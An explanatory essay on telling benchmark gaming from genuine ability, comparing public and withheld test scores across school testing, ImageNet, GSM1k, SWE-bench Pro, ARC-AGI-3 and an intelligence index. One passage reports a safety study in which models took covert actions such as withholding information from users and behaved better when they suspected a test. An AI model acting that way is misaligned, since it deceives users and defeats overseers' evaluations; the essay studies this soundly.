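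A comparison with a system that nobody could have tuned to the test helps to separate these causes. Suppose the tester also runs an older agent, B, whose developer finished it before the tester published any claims. B scores 70% on the public claims and 62% on the withheld ones. If *P* is the public score and *W* the withheld score, the excess gap of the new agent, A, is

$$(P_A - W_A) - (P_B - W_B) = (80 - 60) - (70 - 62) = 12 \text{ points}.$$

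B lost 8 points although it had no chance to prepare, so harder or different claims probably explain about 8 points of A's 20-point drop as well. The other 12 points need another explanation. They also reverse the ranking, since A leads B by 10 points on the public claims but trails it by 2 on the withheld ones.

Economists call this calculation "difference in differences", and it depends on assumptions that the tester can only partly check. B must be untuned. If its developer had practiced on similar claims, subtracting B's gap would understate the effect of A's preparation. Any change of harness between the two sets has to affect both agents equally. The most demanding assumption is that an untuned A would have lost exactly as many points as B on the withheld claims. If A is worse than B at reading handwriting, and the withheld claims include more handwritten forms, A's score will fall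 further than B's even without preparation.

The excess gap also depends on whether one measures the loss in points or in odds. B's odds of success fell by a factor of 0.70, from 70:30 to 62:38. If A's odds fell by the same factor, its score would drop from 80% to about 74%, making the excess gap 14 points instead of 12. The choice matters much more near the top of the scale. For an agent that scores 98% on the public claims, a loss like B's would be 8 points by the first method and less than one point by the second. Excess gaps are therefore hard to interpret when scores are close to 100%.

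With 100 claims in each set, the standard error of the excess gap is about 9 points if all four scores vary independently. If A and B tend to fail on the same claims, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 6.5 points. An excess gap of 12 points would not be clear evidence of anything in either case. With 1,000 claims in each set, the standard error would fall to 2 or 3 points.

An excess gap estimates how much A gained from anything specific to the public claims, including leaked answers and accidental overfitting, so even a precisely measured gap doesn't prove gaming. A small gap doesn't rule out gaming either, since a trick such as denying every doubtful claim may work equally well on both sets.

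### Schoolchildren, photographs and arithmetic problems

Schools had this problem before AI developers did. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz et al., 1991) studied third-grade math in a large US school district where teachers were under pressure to raise test scores. In the 1980s, the district replaced its standardized test with one from a competing publisher. Scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got to know the new test. When a random sample of classes then took the old test, pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than on the test they were used to.

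Both tests rated pupils against a national sample, which corresponds to B here. A harder test is harder for the national sample too, so difficulty alone shouldn't lower a pupil's standing. The two publishers' samples may have differed, but that would make the same one of the two tests look harder each time. Pupils in this district did worse on whichever test their teachers were not preparing them for, which is hard to explain without the preparation.

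In image recognition, one large gap had little to do with preparing models for the test. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original recipe for ImageNet to collect a new test set, ImageNetV2. Models scored between 11 and 14 percentage points lower on it. They kept nearly the same order, and those with the highest scores on the old images lost slightly less than the others. Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the old test set for years, but if overfitting to it had caused the drop, one would expect the leading models to lose more.

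Almost any pair of models in that study has an excess gap close to zero, but this would also happen if they had all overfitted equally. None of the models could serve as an untuned comparison, since all their developers knew ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found a better explanation for the drop in scores in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. The collectors of the new set had chosen images by how often human raters agreed with the label, but they used few raters per image, so the new set contained more ambiguous images than the old one. Correcting for this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

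GSM1k gives clearer evidence of overfitting. Researchers at Scale AI released it in 2024 as a counterpart to GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems and matched them to the old ones by the number of steps and by how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Every model faced the same problems, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain why only some scored lower. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to have larger gaps. Still, even the models with the largest gaps solved many of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic in addition to memorizing parts of the test.

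### Private code and withheld safety scenarios

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from open-source projects and 276 tasks from startups' proprietary code, which web crawlers cannot reach. When Scale AI released it in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the proprietary ones. The gap was larger for GPT-5, which scored 23.1% and 14.9%.

GPT-5's gap of 8.2 points is 3.3 points larger than Claude Opus 4.1's. At these sample sizes, the difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.1 is also a poor stand-in for B, because its developer could train on open-source code too. Both models' gaps may come from familiarity with public projects, but company code also differs from open-source code, with private conventions and less documentation. Faulty tasks, which are common in the public set, could distort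 the comparison in either direction. The figures are good evidence that these two models were less useful on private code than their public scores suggested, but not that anyone gamed the test.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 safety study by Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had a much better comparison system. The study trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user, then tested them in 26 sets of scenarios unlike those used in the training. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. Here B is o3 before the training. It faced the same withheld scenarios, so easier scenarios can't explain the improvement.

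The models sometimes remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. They took covert actions more often when the researchers made them less likely to recognize a test. Withholding the scenarios ruled out that the models had merely learned the right response to particular situations, but not that they behaved better because they recognized a test.

### Leaked brain scans that did not raise the score

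*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing leaked test images from a popular collection of brain scans hardly changed the score, although removing leaked material should lower it. The collection has four classes (three kinds of tumor, and no tumor). Of the 1,600 images in its official test set, 460 (about 29%) had a near-identical copy in the training set.

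The researchers trained nine types of neural network on the collection, three times each. They scored them on the full test set, on the test set without the 460 leaked images, and on 559 images from another collection. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in the four classes, for four of the networks and the average of all nine:

| Network | Official test | Without leaked images | Other collection |
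| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 86.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 95.0% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Swin-T | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Average of nine | 88.7% | 89.6% | 85.7% |

On average, the networks did 0.9 points better without the leaked images and 3 points worse on the other collection. Only ResNet-18 did better on the other collection, although the paper's text puts the number at three.

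Vangala and colleagues give several possible reasons for the stable scores. The training may have been too short for the networks to memorize individual scans, or the leaked images may have been harder than the rest, which would hide a benefit from memorization. To check this, the researchers used two image models with no training on these collections as a comparison, the biomedical model BiomedCLIP and the general-purpose model CLIP. They tested them only on whether each image showed a tumor.

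BiomedCLIP got 89.1% of the leaked images and 85.6% of the others right, which suggests that the leaked images were easier. But CLIP got 86.5% of the leaked images and 96.6% of the others right, which suggests that they were much harder. A trained network that did equally well on both groups would have an excess gap of −3.5 points compared with BiomedCLIP and +10.1 points compared with CLIP. An excess gap can therefore depend heavily on the choice of B, even when B has certainly never been exposed to the test. The researchers reported the attempt as a failure instead of choosing the result that suited them.

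The 1,140 images without near-identical copies were also contaminated. Different scans of the same patient look much alike, and the tumor images in one of the main sources came from only 233 patients. Of the 201 test images the researchers could trace to a patient, 192 showed a patient who was also in the training set. Removing the copies therefore left a great deal of leakage, so the experiment mostly compares one contaminated group of images with another.

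There was also a shortcut unrelated to copies. The images without tumors came from a different source than most of those with tumors, and the files from each source had typical sizes and formats. A simple program given only this file information distinguished tumor from no tumor with 95.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 98.9% for the best network. The networks weren't given the file information, but processing can leave similar traces in the pixels. They could therefore have reached their high scores by recognizing tumors or largely by recognizing where an image came from.

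The other collection is a weaker check than it looks. The researchers removed all images that overlapped with the training data, leaving the 559, but the networks had been trained on other images from the same collection. Some of the collection's labels are also wrong. Properly testing whether the networks recognize tumors would require scans from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training set.

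The researchers' control set of chest X-rays shows how much the source of withheld data matters. The program that saw only file information scored 99.2% on randomly withheld parts of the training data, but 49.6%, no better than guessing, on the official test set. The connection between file information and diagnosis didn't hold in the official test set, so testing only on withheld training data would have made a useless shortcut look nearly perfect.

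### ARC-AGI-3 scores and the dispute over harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 has no official gap between public and withheld scores, because ARC Prize Foundation never reports scores on the public environments. The public environments are easier than the private ones, and nobody can verify that a system's designers haven't used them. The official leaderboard shows only scores on the semi-private set, so a rise in those scores has to be interpreted without an official public score for comparison.

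The score is not a success rate. Each environment has several levels, and a system earns credit for a completed level according to how many actions it needed:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2.$$

The human action count comes from a roughly typical player among those who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. To limit costs, however, the Foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human count, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. Later levels count more than earlier ones.

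At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, GPT 5.4 with 0.20% and Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. Since each completed level earns at least 4%, Opus 4.6 can't have completed more than about an eighth of the levels, weighted by importance. By September, GPT-6 Astra had raised the best score to 62.7% on the standard harness. Astra could have reached that score by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by completing fewer levels more efficiently.

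Such a large rise on secret environments could come from better general reasoning, training on many similar puzzles, or both. To tell these apart, a tester could run Astra and Opus 4.6 on interactive puzzles in a completely different format, which neither developer had reason to prepare for. If Astra's lead were much smaller there, preparation for the original type of puzzle would be a likely reason. The comparison would only work if the new puzzles were not so easy or so hard that both models scored about the same.

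Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public environments, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the environment TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids and give valid commands, so the interface didn't cause its 0% on TR87 without the harness.

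ARC Prize Foundation also takes these results as clear evidence that gains from a harness don't carry over from seen to unseen environments. The results only weakly support that claim, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three environments the harnesses were built for. They show that a harness can help enormously in one unfamiliar environment and not at all in another, which is a good reason to distrust a harness's average over a few environments. Measuring the loss from seen to unseen environments would also require the results on the original three.

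The argument about harnesses became more important in September, when Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to manage what the model keeps in context over many turns. OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated, while the Foundation treated the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models. The 37-point difference is between two settings for one model, so it doesn't measure progress over time or a gap between public and withheld tasks.

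The Foundation's paper contains arguments for both sides. It argues that truly general systems won't need special help with a new task, which is why the launch rules allowed only a short prompt and the model's own reply from the previous turn. But it also predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will become part of the models' services. Prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. Outsiders also can't see which tools a company uses behind its interface, so even a test run without a harness may include some.

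Counting context management as part of the system makes sense if it also helps with unrelated long tasks. If it helps only with ARC-AGI-3, the 99.9% is weak evidence of how well the system would do on other work. A fair comparison between companies would also let each one use its own features, because a rival's model might gain just as much from them. Until such a comparison exists, the 62.7% is better for ranking Astra against other models. The 99.9% is relevant to customers who will use the same OpenAI features, to the extent that their work resembles these puzzles.

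### Raising the private share of an index

Artificial Analysis tripled the share of private tests in its Intelligence Index within about two months, partly to prevent gaming. If some models owed their scores to public questions, they should have lost ground. Some did, but the company replaced many of the tests at the same time:

| Version (2026) | Private share | Main changes to the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
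| 4.1.1 (August) | 20% | New grading models, newer version of τ³-Banking |
| 4.2 (September) | 40% | AA-Briefcase (private) and GDP.pdf (public) in, GPQA Diamond out |
| 4.3 (September) | 45% | AutomationBench-AA (private) in place of τ³-Banking, newer Terminal-Bench |
| 5.0 (October) | 60% | FrontierCode 2.0 (private), HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science (both public) in, four tests out |

In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third among models with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had 54 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had 51. In early September, when the private share doubled to 40%, Meta rose from fifth or lower to third among the labs, SpaceXAI ranked fourth, and Moonshot fell from third to fifth (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

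Meta had meanwhile released a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, which came fourth on AA-Briefcase, so Meta's rise may have nothing to do with the tests being withheld. The new tests also measure different skills. AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points added to the private share. The other five came from giving more weight to two existing tests. If a model scored 20 points lower on those two than on the tests that lost weight, the shift would lower its overall score by only one point, so reweighting alone could hardly have reordered models that were several points apart.

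A month earlier, version 4.1.1 had kept the same tests but used newer models as graders, and the ranking changed much less. Artificial Analysis described the rankings as "largely consistent". Unstable grading is therefore unlikely to have caused the later changes, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of new tests and new models.

The individual results don't show a simple effect of secrecy either. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on version 4.2 of the index and by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase. Under the conversion Artificial Analysis now uses, those 85 points add only about 0.6 points to the index, so most of Astra's lead over its predecessor must have come from the other tests.

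For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis raised the private share by five points and kept the weight of each category the same, according to a post reproduced by The Code. The update doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because the company raised the private share by replacing a customer-service test with a test of business software, and it also switched to a harder version of Terminal-Bench.

The largest change came with version 5.0. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the lead of the best model over the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets others download it) grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, though Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. IT之家 concludes that the new index removed gains from optimizing for public questions.

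The details fit that conclusion poorly. IT之家 says the differences are most striking on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, but Artificial Analysis counts neither test as private. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. This public test has a weight of 10%, so it alone accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. The entire increase in the private share came from one new test, FrontierCode 2.0. On that test, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, slightly more than Google's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon, with 25.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro did lead the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, which is consistent with tuning to public tests but also with being good at command-line work.

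Artificial Analysis could answer the question much more directly with a test that has public and private parts of the same kind, such as AutomationBench. If the company ran the same models on both parts in the same harness, it could calculate an excess gap for each pair, and differences between office work and customer service would no longer distort the result. Ranking the same models under the old and new versions of the index would at least remove the effect of new releases.

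### Saturated benchmarks

Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a public science test, because models had saturated it. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to its ceiling and the differences between them could be chance. Critics of public benchmarks sometimes treat saturation as a sign of gaming. If gaming were the main cause, private benchmarks should saturate more slowly.

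Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and 29 of the 60 were saturated. Even if none of the four private ones had been saturated, a one-sided test would have put the probability of that happening by chance at about 6%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers compared a continuous measure, which is somewhat more informative than a count, but four benchmarks are still far too few to show that privacy makes no difference.

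The measure itself also leaves room for doubt. It compares the difference between the best and the fifth-best score, *s*₁ − *s*₅, with the standard error of that difference:

$$\text{saturation index} = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error}}\right)^2\right].$$

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable, and Akhtar and colleagues regard 0.7 or more as high. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 93%. Their method gives an index of 0.89, which counts as high saturation. Using the actual number of questions gives 0.03, which counts as low. The two methods rank the 60 benchmarks in nearly the same order, but put only 18% in the same category.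 The claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks by saturation.

The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling. If five models all score about 30% on a very hard test, the index is high even though none of them can do most of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the more consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together.

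The larger problem with using saturation as evidence is that a private test guards against some kinds of preparation but doesn't stop scores from rising as agents improve. If agents become very good at insurance claims, several of them will score 97% on both the public and the withheld claims. Both sets are then saturated, though nobody has gamed either. Akhtar and colleagues likewise describe saturation as desirable if it reflects real mastery of the task. Gaming can also happen long before saturation, for example when a developer uses leaked answers to raise an agent's score from 20% to 35%.

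To find out why a benchmark is saturated, testers should write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and give them to the top models and to an older model that nobody tuned to the benchmark. If the top models fall from 97% to 80% while the older model stays at 75%, the top models have learned a good deal that works only on the old tasks, although they may still be the better choice for the job.
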